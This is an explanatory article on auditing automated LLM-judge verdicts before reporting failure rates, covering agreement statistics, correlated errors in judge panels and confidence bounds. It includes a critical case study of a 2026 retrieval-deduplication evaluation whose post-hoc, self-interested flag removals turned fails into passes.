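# Human audits of automated evaluation verdicts: sorting flags, defective items and uncertain cases before reporting failure rates

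## How automated verdicts become a failure rate

Developers and researchers test AI systems on large collections of questions and tasks (benchmarks) and report the result as a rate, such as 3% of questions failed or 71% of tasks solved. People don't read most of the outputs. Instead, a program runs tests on each output, or a second AI model reads it and judges whether it is acceptable, and the published rate is calculated from these verdicts. Some verdicts are wrong, so in a human audit, people review the cases marked as failures, sort them by what went wrong, if anything, and recalculate the rate.

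The practice has few settled rules. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### From an output to a flag

An item is one test question or task, together with either a reference answer (the answer, database query or program patch that the benchmark's makers treat as correct) or tests that a correct solution has to pass. The system under test produces an output for each item. For code, the verdict usually comes from a test suite, a script that runs the program and checks its output. A script is rarely enough for answers in ordinary prose, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. The best tools for recognising that two sentences are equivalent are language models, the same kind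 of system that is under test. Evaluators therefore give the question, the reference answer and the output to a language model, called the judge, and instruct it to choose among a few verdicts such as "correct" and "incorrect". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the same process in its guidance on testing AI agents, but calls an item a "task", each attempt at it a "trial", and the judge or test suite a "grader".

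Evaluators who distrust a single judge can use a panel of judges and combine their votes, usually by majority. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used five models from five companies to compare pairs of answers. One answer in each pair came from the unchanged system (the baseline), and the other came from the same system after duplicate passages were removed from the text it receives along with the question (the treatment). A pair counted as a flag, an automated verdict that something went wrong, if the panel's majority called the two answers materially different. The raw failure rate is the number of flags divided by the number of pairs.

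raw rate = flags / items

### How far judges agree with people

A flag can be wrong. For example, Anthropic describes a model that failed an evaluation as written while finding a better solution for the user. Evaluators have to measure how often flags are wrong, and raw agreement between the automated judge and a human is a poor guide to this.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares an automated judge's verdicts with those of human raters on legal answers by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The two agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the judge marked 37.9% incorrect and the human raters only 28.0%. The failure rates differed by almost ten points because nearly all the disagreements went in the same direction. In 10.8% of all answers, the judge marked the answer incorrect and the raters accepted it, for instance where it was accurate but less specific than the judge required. The reverse happened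 in only 0.9%. More than a quarter of the judge's flags were therefore false.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) found that a judge checking bibliographic entries also tended to be too strict. A human reviewer checked 521 of its labels and agreed with 80.4%. The judge repeatedly marked an identifier as wrong when a paper had two valid ones, one for the preprint and one for the published version, while the reviewer accepted either. Substituting the human labels changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, because exact text matching had already settled 94.1% of the fields and left few for the judge to decide.

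Raw agreement also flatters a judge because two raters who both pass most answers will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave out verdicts at their usual rates without looking at the answers. In the legal case, the judge passed 62.1% of the answers and the people passed 72.0%, so by chance both would pass 44.7% and both would fail 10.6%, for a chance agreement of 55.3%. Kappa is (88.3 − 55.3) / (100 − 55.3), or 0.74. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a convention from 1977, researchers call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect".

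When failures are rare, kappa can fall to zero while raw agreement stays above 90%. Suppose a judge flags 20 of 400 answers, a human reviewer also finds 20 wrong, and only one answer is on both lists. They agree on that answer and the 361 they both passed, which is 362 of 400, or 90.5%. Two raters who each failed 5% of answers at random would also be expected to agree on 90.5%, so kappa is 0. Raw agreement is high because both passed most of the answers, but 19 of the judge's 20 flags are false. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a literature review, tested language models on screening papers for inclusion. Model and human agreed on 48 of 53 papers, nearly the same percentage, but kappa was 0.78. The human had kept 38 papers and dropped 15, and with that split agreement by chance is much less likely.

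A kappa of zero does not always mean the judge is bad, though. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe a benchmark of paired responses whose standard loading script always put the better response first. This made every human label identical, so kappa was 0.000 for every judge, good or bad. An audit in which the reviewer accepts nearly everything comes close to that situation, so a two-by-two table of counts is more informative than kappa there.

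After Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, raw agreement on that benchmark exceeded kappa by about 10 points on average across 21 judges. The gap was about 6 points for the strongest models and 21 for the weakest, an 8-billion-parameter model with 82.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.62. Norman and colleagues report gaps of 34 to 41 points on another benchmark, MT-Bench, but the raw figure there excludes items the humans called ties, which probably accounts for part of the difference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

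Some automated judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on scoring answers against reference answers. On 1,994 samples, 27 of the models matched the level of agreement among trained annotators, a kappa of 0.80. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, agreement was 0.71 between the judge and humans and 0.76 among humans. These results show that judges can be useful, but they are weaker evidence that a failure rate is accurate. Kappa averages over all the verdicts, while a failure rate depends on the flagged cases. Those may be only a few percent of the total, so a judge with a respectable kappa can still be wrong about most of them.

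### Why a panel is not several independent opinions

Probability theory favors a panel of judges if each is right more often than not and they err independently. The majority is then right more often than any one judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as judges are added. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were compared with 100 human labels per item. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns should have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, and its best single member reached 71.8%.

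The reason is that the judges failed on the same items. Statisticians express this as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391 the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against roughly 0.02% for independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people themselves disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. But a separate test, in which the judges picked the better of two responses, gave almost the same effective number, 1.99.

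Those were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and better models have not removed the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges built from five small open models provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. The paper then tested three much stronger judges from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91–93% of the time, yet the correlation between their errors rose to 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. The three therefore provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for how hard the items were for the weaker judges barely changed the correlation on that benchmark.

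Using a judge with a different design does not guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns only probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On 84 gradings where Jev was most confidently wrong, three ordinary language-model judges repeated its wrong answer in 96.0% of their 252 verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On six of the seven datasets with graded scales, Jev and all three language models also scored the work lower than human raters did. A panel of judges that share this severity will vote for the same false flags.

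Majority voting often adds little. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns replies to users showing signs of psychosis, the majority vote of three judges agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.74, while the best single judge reached 0.75.

Papers that use panels tend to report Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's measure to three or more raters. It averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance given the overall frequency of each verdict. Schelpe's five judges had a kappa of 0.775 on the larger of two test sets. Kappa measures how consistent the judges are with each other, and it rises when they share a mistake, so someone outside the panel has to check whether a unanimous flag is right.

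### The five categories of an audit

Schelpe's audit also supplies a scheme for the human reviewer, who puts each flag into one of five categories. The examples below are invented.

| Category | Example | In the numerator? | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failure: the reviewer upholds the flag | Asked for the capital of Australia, the baseline answers "Canberra" and the treatment "Sydney" | Yes | Yes |
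| False flag: the reviewer finds the output acceptable | The baseline dates the first Moon landing to "1969", the treatment to "July 1969" | No | Yes |
| Treatment-at-least-as-good case: the answers differ, and the treatment's is equal or better | Asked who wrote *Frankenstein*, the baseline answers "Percy Shelley" and the treatment "Mary Shelley" | No | Yes |
| Defective item: the question, reference answer or tests are wrong | "How many moons does it have?", with no planet named | No | No |
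| Uncertain case: the reviewer cannot decide | "Was the novel a success?", where the source gives good sales and bad reviews | Yes, since the panel's verdict stands | Yes |

The treatment-at-least-as-good category makes sense only when there is a baseline. It covers pairs in which both answers are poor and the treatment's answer is no worse than the baseline's. Such a pair may well be a failure of the system, but it is not evidence against the change that the comparison was meant to test.

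Which categories leave the numerator, the denominator or both is the exclusion rule. Under the rule in the table the failure rate after review, the audited rate, is

audited rate = (confirmed failures + uncertain cases) / (items − defective items)

Suppose an evaluation of 200 items produces 10 flags, a raw rate of 5.0%. The reviewer confirms 3, calls 4 false, and finds 1 case where the treatment did at least as well, 1 defective item and 1 case that the reviewer cannot resolve. Counting the uncertain case as a failure and removing the defective item from the total gives an audited rate of (3 + 1) / (200 − 1), or 2.0%. The uncertain case could instead be dropped from both counts, which gives 3 / 198, or 1.5%. The choice of rule can matter more with real counts than it does here.

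Removing a defective item from the flagged cases lowers the failure rate, because it subtracts one from both the numerator and the larger denominator. With 10 flags among 200 cases, removing one means the rate falls from 5% to about 4.5%. A reviewer who reads only the flags will never find defective items among the 190 passes, or any failures the judges missed.

### How high the true rate could be

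Even with perfect verdicts, 200 items are a sample, and another 200 would give a somewhat different count. Careful reports therefore add an upper bound. The Wilson 95% upper bound is the top end of a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate:

upper bound = [ p + z²/(2n) + z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96, the number of standard errors for 95% confidence. For 6 failures in 200, p is 0.03. The term z²/(2n) is 0.0096, the square root is 0.0130, and 1.96 times that is 0.0255. The numerator is therefore 0.0651 and the denominator is 1.0192. Dividing them gives 0.0639, or 6.4%.

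The simpler textbook formula, p plus 1.96 standard errors, would give an upper bound of 5.4%. It calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which makes it very inaccurate when failures are rare. With no failures, it gives an upper bound of zero. Wilson's method uses the standard error that would hold if the true rate equaled the bound, and it gives 1.9% for 0 failures in 200.

A developer cannot show that the true failure rate is below 5% with 6 failures in 200, even though the observed rate is 3%. The upper confidence bound is 5.03% with four failures and 4.3% with three, so at this sample size a single false flag can decide whether a system passes.

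The formula treats each verdict as correct and each item as one independent observation, so it accounts for sampling error but not for judges' errors. Five votes on each of 200 items are still 200 observations, so adding judges does not enlarge the sample. Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of pooling votes as if each were separate evidence. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the pooled test found one set of responses significantly better when a test that counted each item once did not.

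## The retrieval deduplication audit of 2026

Many AI products answer questions from a collection of documents. A search program finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's prompt along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The same passage often appears more than once, because several documents contain it or the collection holds one document twice, and the user pays for the model to read every copy. In May 2026, Schelpe, whose company sells a tool that removes the duplicates, published a test of whether removing them makes answers worse.

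The tool deletes only exact copies of a passage and always keeps the first, so the model loses no information. If two passages differ by a single character, both stay. The model's answer can still change, because models are sensitive to a prompt's length and repetition, and because they sometimes answer the same prompt differently. Some harm is possible, but a lot would be surprising.

### Four models, five judges and a limit of 5%

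Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered every question twice, once with all the passages (the baseline) and once with the copies deleted (the treatment). The first corpus was rag-datasets' *rag-mini-wikipedia*, a small public subset of an older question-answering dataset. With 400 questions per model, it yielded 1,600 pairs of answers. Few of the 15 passages retrieved per question were copies, so the treatment shortened the text by only about 14%. Schelpe built the second corpus to be far more repetitive, with about 3.5 copies of each distinct passage, so the treatment deleted 72% of the text. This part used 200 questions per model, or 800 pairs, to save money.

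The judges were the four models under test plus Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so every pair of answers had one judge that had written both. Each judge read both answers and called them equivalent, slightly different or materially different. The instructions defined these verdicts and gave four worked examples, so that judges would not mistake a change of wording for a change of fact.

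A model passed on a corpus if the Wilson 95% upper bound on its rate of material differences was below 5%. A model could pass with up to 11 flags on 400 questions but only 3 on 200, so the smaller sample made the second test stricter.

The models failed five of the eight tests based on the panel's verdicts alone. Llama failed on the first corpus, and all four models failed on the second. Schelpe then reviewed flags by hand and recalculated the rates, and every model passed on both corpora.

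| Model | Corpus | Flags before audit | Upper bound | Failures after audit | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | First | 7 of 400 | 3.57% | 1 of 400 | 1.40% |
| GPT-5.1 | First | 6 of 400 | 3.23% | 4 of 399 | 2.55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | First | 11 of 400 | 4.86% | 6 of 399 | 3.24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | First | 18 of 400 | 7.00% | 6 of 398 | 3.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Second | 6 of 200 | 6.39% | 1 of 200 | 2.78% |
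| GPT-5.1 | Second | 7 of 200 | 7.05% | 2 of 198 | 3.61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 6 of 200 | 6.39% | 3 of 199 | 4.34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Second | 4 of 200 | 5.03% | 0 of 198 | 1.90% |

The paper omits the first three pre-audit upper bounds, but they can be calculated from the formula. Across all models, the audit cut the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.1% on the first corpus and from 2.9% to 0.8% on the second. A further 50 pairs from longer prompts produced no flags, but 50 pairs are too few to meet the 5% limit, because the upper bound is 7.1% even with no failures.

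### The verdicts on 29 flags

The paper reports verdicts in five categories for 29 flags, 10 from the first corpus and 19 from the second. It gives figures for the second corpus and for both combined, so those for the first can be found by subtraction. Under its exclusion rule, only confirmed failures and uncertain cases still count as failures, and defective items are also removed from the total.

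| Label in the paper | Category | First corpus | Second corpus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truly_wrong | Confirmed failure | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| judges_overflag | False flag | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| dedup_better | Treatment-at-least-as-good case | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| bad_question | Defective item | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| uncertain | Uncertain case | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer upheld 4 of the 29 flags and marked none as "uncertain". Both confirmed failures on the first corpus came from Llama, whose answers were cut off or incomplete but contained nothing false. Schelpe suspects that the service hosting the model was responsible, but still counted them as failures. The two confirmed failures on the second corpus came from Gemini, whose answers contained different factual claims after the duplicates were removed.

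The definition of a defective item is broad enough to include questions whose answer does not follow from the retrieved passages. Such a question may be sound, and the search may have missed the right passage. The model then has to guess or decline to answer. If it declined with the full prompt but guessed wrongly with the shortened one, the treatment did harm, and classifying the item as defective would hide that harm. The paper does not break down the nine cases, so readers cannot tell whether any were like this.

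Even a confirmed failure does not prove that deleting copies caused the change. *Merlin* (Schelpe, 2026), a companion paper about the tool, tested how much the models' scores vary when identical prompts are sent three times at the least random setting. No scores varied when the models had to find an item hidden in a long text. On a classification task, GPT-5.1's score varied on 1 of 10 examples and Llama's on 3 of 10. The retrieval study reports no such check on its own questions. Running the full prompt twice and showing both answers to the panel would have revealed how many flags appear when nothing has changed.

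The raw counts suggest that many flags were noise of this kind. The treatment deleted about five times as much of the text in the second corpus as in the first, but the share of flagged pairs was almost the same. The questions and passages also differed, so this evidence is weak, but it supports the view that deleting copies does little damage.

The companion paper also reports results from automatic scoring, without a panel. Across 40 comparisons of models and tasks, the average change in score was zero. But at most about 1% of the text in those prompts was duplicate, so the tool had very little to delete. For prompts that are mostly copies, Schelpe relies on the audited result from the second corpus.

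### The review of disputed pairs

In a separate review, Schelpe read 161 of the 212 first-corpus pairs on which the judges disagreed and decided for each whether the treatment's answer was factually acceptable. The sample included pairs from each of the three majority verdicts.

| Panel's majority verdict | Pairs reviewed | Acceptable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 61 | 59 | 2 |
| Minor differences | 79 | 78 | 1 |
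| Material difference | 21 | 19 | 2 |
| Total | 161 | 156 | 5 |

The reviewer upheld only 2 of the 21 material verdicts, and 3 of the 5 wrong answers were in pairs that the panel had passed. The paper reports chance-level agreement between the panel and the reviewer (kappa = −0.002).

That figure matches the counts if "minor differences" is treated as a rejection by the panel. The panel then rejects 100 answers and the reviewer rejects 5, with 3 in common. They agree on 62 of the 161 pairs (38.5%), and 38.6% agreement is expected by chance. But minor differences were not flags and did not count toward the failure rate. If only the material verdicts count as rejections, the panel and reviewer agree on 139 pairs (86.3%), against 84.7% expected by chance. Kappa is then 0.11, which is still poor agreement but slightly better than chance. Wrong answers were also more common among the flagged pairs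 (2 of 21) than among the rest (3 of 140), as expected if the flags are informative, but two cases are too few to establish that.

Much of the disagreement arises because the panel and the reviewer had different tasks. The panel compared two answers, while the reviewer checked whether one of them was acceptable. Suppose the baseline dates a treaty to 1848, the treatment dates it to 1850, and 1850 is correct. The panel should call the difference material, and the reviewer should still accept the treatment's answer. If both answers give the same wrong date, the panel should call them equivalent even though the reviewer should reject the treatment's answer. Schelpe describes the 19 accepted answers as a false-positive rate of 90.5%. That is a fair measure of how often these flags fell on acceptable answers, but it is weak evidence that the judges cannot recognise a material difference.

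The rate also applies only to disputed pairs. The review left out flags on which all five judges agreed, and those may be more reliable. Schelpe calls the 1,388 undisputed pairs "unanimous EQUIVALENT", but in the results table a majority of judges found only about 1,330 of the 1,600 pairs equivalent. Some of the 1,388 must therefore have received a different verdict, and some of those may have been flags.

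### How many flags a human read

Schelpe writes in the retrieval paper's account of the audit, and again in its conclusion, that a human reviewed every pair with a material verdict on both corpora. The companion paper repeats this claim, but the table that describes the audits does not support it.

On the first corpus that table lists ten flags, chosen as a stratified sample. Yet the number of failures there fell from 42 to 17, so 25 flags disappeared. Llama alone lost 12, more than the whole sample. (The table also gives the ten as 27% of the flags, which would mean there were 37 of them and not 42.)

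The review of disputed pairs probably supplied the other verdicts. It covered 21 flags, and the reviewer judged 19 of the answers acceptable. The reviewer also removed eight flags from the ten-flag sample, so the two reviews could account for the 25 removed flags if two of those flags were in both. In that case the reviewer read 27 to 29 of the 42 flags, and the other 13 to 15 were counted as failures unread. Counting them this way would be cautious, but the claim that a human read every flag would still be false. The paper doesn't state which review removed which flag.

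Llama passed on the first corpus only because of removals that the listed ten-flag audit does not explain. The audit's sample contained four false flags and four defective items, and only two of the defective items were Llama's. Even if all four false flags were Llama's, the audit could have removed at most 6 of Llama's 18 flags. That would leave 12 failures in 398 and an upper bound of 5.2%, which is a fail.

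The second corpus had 23 flags. The reviewer read 19 of them, which the table describes as the full set. Six failures remained after the audit, and the reviewer had confirmed only two, both Gemini's. Judging by the counts for each model, the other four (one each for Claude and Gemini, two for GPT-5.1) appear to be the unread flags, which stayed in the count. Reading them could only have lowered the failure rates, so leaving them unread did not help the models pass.

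The size of the second sample is a more serious problem. According to a note on the results table, the counts cover only pairs with a verdict from all five judges, and the table has 200 pairs per model, or 800 in all. But Schelpe gives the number of complete pairs as 643 in the same section, so either the note or the denominators must be wrong. If 643 is the right total and the missing pairs are spread evenly, each model had about 160. With three failures, Gemini would then have an upper bound of about 5.4% on its failure rate, which is too high to pass.

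The paper has other inconsistencies. The methods section lists the four systems tested as Claude, Llama and two configurations of Gemini, one with the provider's prompt caching and one without. GPT-5.1 is missing from that list but has its own row in the results. In the text, each judge's agreement with the panel majority is between 95.2% and 98.5%, but in the accompanying table it ranges from 79.1% to 96.2%. Schelpe posted the paper on May 8, three days after the main run, and haste may explain some of these conflicts. Outsiders cannot resolve them because the public deposit contains the paper but no individual verdicts.

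### What the preregistration covered

Researchers preregister a study by fixing its method in a dated document before they collect the data, so that they can't later choose rules that give the result they want. On May 5, 2026, Schelpe timestamped a protocol with FreeTSA, a free online service that signs a short fingerprint computed from the file, together with the time. Anyone who has the file can then verify that it existed at that moment and has not changed since. But nobody can read the protocol from its fingerprint, and the public deposit does not include the protocol.

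The two papers describe the scope of the timestamped protocol differently. In the companion paper, Schelpe writes that it covers the methodology of both papers and builds on another protocol stamped earlier the same day. The retrieval paper says only that the timestamp applies to the 400-question run and to the methods sections on the benchmarks and the judging panel. The five verdicts and their effects on the count first appear in the results, not in those methods sections.

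The order of events also suggests that the audit came after the timestamp. Schelpe explains that disagreement over 161 pairs motivated the audit of the headline figures, and those pairs came from the 400-question run, which itself took place after the timestamp. The decision to remove flags from the count was therefore almost certainly made after results were known. One sentence in the methods section also seems to predate the audit. It describes the outcome on the second corpus as "borderline at the strict UCL test" (UCL is the upper confidence limit), which fits the upper bounds of 5.0% to 7.1% before the audit much better than the 1.9% to 4.3% after it.

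The evidence of preregistration is even weaker for the second, repetitive corpus, on which all four models went from failing to passing. The preregistration statement mentions only the 400-question run, and the paper's list of dated runs has no entry for the repetitive corpus.

Adding an audit late can be reasonable, because a researcher may not learn until the data are in that the judges are too strict and their flags need checking. But the paper labels the 5% limit as preregistered without showing that the rules for what counts as a failure were also fixed in advance. Those rules matter as much as the limit when two or three flags separate a pass from a fail.

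### The reviewer's interest and the proposed remedy

The human reviewer was the paper's only author, who is also the founder and chief executive of Corbenic AI, the company that makes the deduplication tool Merlin. Corbenic AI's *merlin-langchain*, a free add-on for a popular programming framework, processes up to 2 gigabytes a month, with an uncapped "Pro tier" for heavier users. Corbenic AI's June 2026 press release, *We Killed AI's Biggest Cost*, advertised Merlin with "13.9 to 71 percent input reduction". The retrieval paper's audit table lists the same reductions for its two corpora. A failure on the second corpus would have left the 71 percent figure without evidence that answers stay as good.

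Every flag the reviewer removed therefore helped the reviewer's own product. The description of the audit doesn't mention a second reader, so we don't know how often another person would have agreed. It also doesn't mention hiding which answer came from the shortened prompt. The reviewer could easily have judged the answers under neutral labels, which would have made the "dedup_better" verdicts more convincing.

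Schelpe acknowledges part of this. The paper lists its limitations roughly in order of severity, and the first is that Schelpe did the reviewing, which risks confirmation bias. That entry does not mention the commercial interest, though the company's name is on the title page. Schelpe also acknowledges that the 161 pairs were not a random sample, that nobody checked the pairs on which all the judges agreed, that the second corpus had fewer questions, and that legal, medical and other specialised documents might give different results.

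The proposed remedy is for an outside reviewer to judge a stratified sample of 30 pairs. The audit reported five-category verdicts for about that many pairs, so the reviewer might as well read all 65 original flags, including those nobody reviewed the first time. Reading them would take a few hours and require Schelpe to release the answers, which are in what the paper calls a "closed benchmark suite".

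As an alternative, Schelpe invites others to repeat the study. A rerun would cost about $30 and would not need Merlin, because a standard Python function deletes exact copies just as well. It would show whether a panel again flags 2% to 3% of pairs, and it could include the missing comparison of the full prompt with itself. It would not show whether the original verdicts were right, since the models would write new answers and someone would have to judge the new flags. As Schelpe points out, any reader can also recompute the upper bounds from the published totals, but those totals depend on one person's unpublished decisions about which flags to remove.

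## The same verdicts counted under different exclusion rules

On the more repetitive corpus in the deduplication study, the panel flagged 23 of 800 pairs of answers (2.9%), and the failure rate after the audit was 0.75%. The answers did not change, so the whole drop came from the reviewer's verdicts and the exclusion rule. The table applies that rule one category at a time. The model columns show each model's remaining failures, and the last column shows which models meet the 5% limit.

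| Counting rule | All pairs | Rate | Claude | GPT-5.1 | Gemini | Llama | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag counts | 23/800 | 2.9% | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 | None |
| 8 false flags removed | 15/800 | 1.9% | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Llama |
| 4 at-least-as-good cases also removed | 11/800 | 1.4% | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Claude, Llama |
| 5 defective items also excluded | 6/795 | 0.75% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | All four |
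| Confirmed failures only | 2/795 | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | All four |

The first and fourth rows match Schelpe's published results. The model counts in the second and third rows are reconstructed. The paper names the model behind each at-least-as-good case (three for Claude, one for Gemini) and each confirmed failure (both for Gemini), and the reduced denominators show which models had the defective items. If the four unread flags stayed in the count, the other removed flags must be false flags.

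The highest rate is eleven times the lowest. The published result required all three kinds of removal. Restoring either the false flags or the defective items makes GPT-5.1 and Gemini fail, and restoring the at-least-as-good cases makes Claude and Gemini fail.

### One verdict either side of the limit

With about 200 questions, a model passes if it has at most three failures. Gemini passed with three failures in 199, so it would have failed if the reviewer had upheld any one of the three Gemini flags excluded from the count. GPT-5.1 would fail after two such reversals, Claude after three and Llama after four. Publishing these numbers next to the word "pass" would take little effort and would show readers that a single judgment could change Gemini's result.

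The sample size matters just as much. Llama failed before the audit with 4 flags in 200 questions. With two more unflagged questions, the bound would have been 4.98% and Llama would have passed without an audit.

Pooling the models would have had the same effect. The bound for 23 flags in 800 pairs is 4.3%, which passes on the raw verdicts. But those 800 pairs come from 200 questions, and a confusing question can make several models fail, so the formula gives a bound that is too tight. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) has a similar problem because it uses five pairs of runs for each programming task. It acknowledges that its statistical test wrongly treats these pairs as independent, so it also reports how many tasks gained and how many lost. The equivalent here would be the number of questions with at least one failure.

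### A defective item is defective for every model

A pass on a question with no right answer is as uninformative as a failure. For example, if the question is "How many moons does it have?" and no planet is named, a model may reply by asking which planet is meant, both with and without duplicate passages. The judges rate the two replies as equivalent, and the pair counts as a success in the denominator.

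Auditors should exclude a defective item for every system, including those that passed it. Schelpe's denominators for Gemini, Claude, Llama and GPT-5.1 are 199, 200, 198 and 198, which suggests that defective questions were excluded only for the models where the panel had flagged them. If all four models answered the same 200 questions, as the design implies, the five exclusions cover two to five distinct questions, and every model should have the same denominator, between 195 and 198.

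Correcting this would not change the outcome, since Gemini's bound with 3 failures in 195 questions is 4.4%. Defective questions that nobody has looked for could change it. With three failures, Gemini still passes if 27 of the 200 questions are defective, but fails if 28 are. The reviewer found 5 defective items among 19 flags, but that share probably overstates the rate among all questions, because a defective question is more likely to produce erratic answers and attract a flag.

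Excluding only flagged items can also produce a false ranking. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 20 of them defective, and two models each fail 16 of the 80 sound ones. The first also fails 10 of the defective questions and the second fails 2. If the audit excludes only the defective questions each model failed, their failure rates are 16/90 (17.8%) and 16/98 (16.3%). The second model appears better, although both failed 20% of the sound questions.

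Clinical trials have procedures for a related problem, patients enrolled by mistake. The plan for a vitamin C trial, *Lessening Organ Dysfunction With Vitamin C (LOVIT) Trial*, allows investigators to exclude such a patient only if the evidence of ineligibility already existed when the patient entered, the patient never received the assigned treatment, nobody has broken the blinding, and two committee members who do not know the patient's group agree. *Statistical analysis plan for transfusion of modified whole blood versus blood components*, written for a trauma trial expected to exclude 10% to 20% of patients, likewise gives the decision to two independent researchers who know neither the treatment nor the outcome.

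An evaluator can copy most of this by having two people read every question, reference answer and set of passages before they see any model's output. Without this check, the evaluator has no list of sound items. *Comparison of two blunt dissection sheath insertion techniques* reports a catheter trial with a similar problem. The trial's forms had no dedicated field for minor departures from the procedure, so the investigators could not identify the patients treated exactly as planned and analysed all 500.

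### Uncertain cases

An evaluator can handle a case that the reviewer could not settle in five ways: keep the automated verdict, count the case as a failure, count it as a pass, drop it, or report a range. Schelpe's rule is to keep the automated verdict. When the reviewer reads only flags, this gives the same result as counting unsettled cases as failures, because every flagged case already has a verdict of failure. The two rules differ once the reviewer also reads passes, because Schelpe's rule leaves an unsettled pass as a pass, while the other counts it as a failure.

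The deduplication audit reported no uncertain cases, but the four apparently unread flags on the second corpus can be treated as uncertain, because nobody knows what a reader would have decided. Keeping the panel's verdict or counting them as failures gives a failure rate of 6/795, or 0.75%. Counting them as passes gives 2/795, and dropping them gives 2/791, both 0.25%. When failures are rare, dropping an uncertain case is not neutral, because it gives almost the same rate as counting the case as a pass.

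The range is therefore 0.25% to 0.75%, and every model passes at both ends, so these four flags do not affect the conclusion. The defective items could affect it, because Schelpe's definition includes questions that the retrieved passages cannot answer, and a sceptical reader might call those uncertain too. The range would then be 2/800 to 11/800, or 0.25% to 1.4%. At the upper end, GPT-5.1 and Gemini have four failures each and do not pass.

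Medical statisticians face the same choice when a trial loses track of patients before recording their outcomes. *Inconsistent Definitions for Intention-To-Treat in Relation to Missing Outcome Data*, a 2012 review of the methods literature, lists the options. Analysts can leave these patients out, assume that all or none of them had the outcome, or assume the worst or best case for the new treatment. They can also report results under two or more of these options to see whether the conclusion changes.

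In those trials the missing fact exists, but some evaluation items have no single right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, give the example of rating whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may take it as an old slur. Both ratings are reasonable, so a score that accepts only one underestimates a model's performance. Dropping every such item is not a good solution, because evaluators still need to test models on judgments about harm and safety, which many people regard as inherently subjective.

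The paper proposes two ways to calculate a range for the failure rate. The "prevalence bound" uses only the share of items with several acceptable answers, while the "partition bound" requires identifying those items and is much narrower. Suppose a judge flags 10 of 200 outputs and 20 of the items are ambiguous. If the evaluator doesn't know which 20, all 10 flags could be on ambiguous items and therefore excusable, so the failure rate is anywhere from 0% to 5%. If the evaluator marks the ambiguous items one by one and finds that only 3 of the flags are on them, the range narrows to 3.5% to 5%, which makes the marking worth the effort.

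The form given to the reviewer also matters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, where a rater must pick one answer, with "response sets", where a rater marks every reasonable answer. Suppose a human and a judge both think that "acceptable" and "wrong" are defensible verdicts on some output. If they are forced to choose and the human picks "acceptable" while the judge picks "wrong", they will appear to disagree although their views are identical. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by validating against forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

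Collecting more forced-choice data cannot fix this. Guerdan and colleagues prove that raters' full views can be recovered only if the form has an option for every combination of answers a rater might find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The person using the results can then decide how to count those cases. A content moderator might treat "maybe toxic" as toxic, and a company claiming that a change is safe should probably treat "maybe worse" as worse. Schelpe's form had an "uncertain" option, but it was meant for reviewers who could not decide, not for those who were sure that two verdicts were defensible.

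### Harm, improvement and chance

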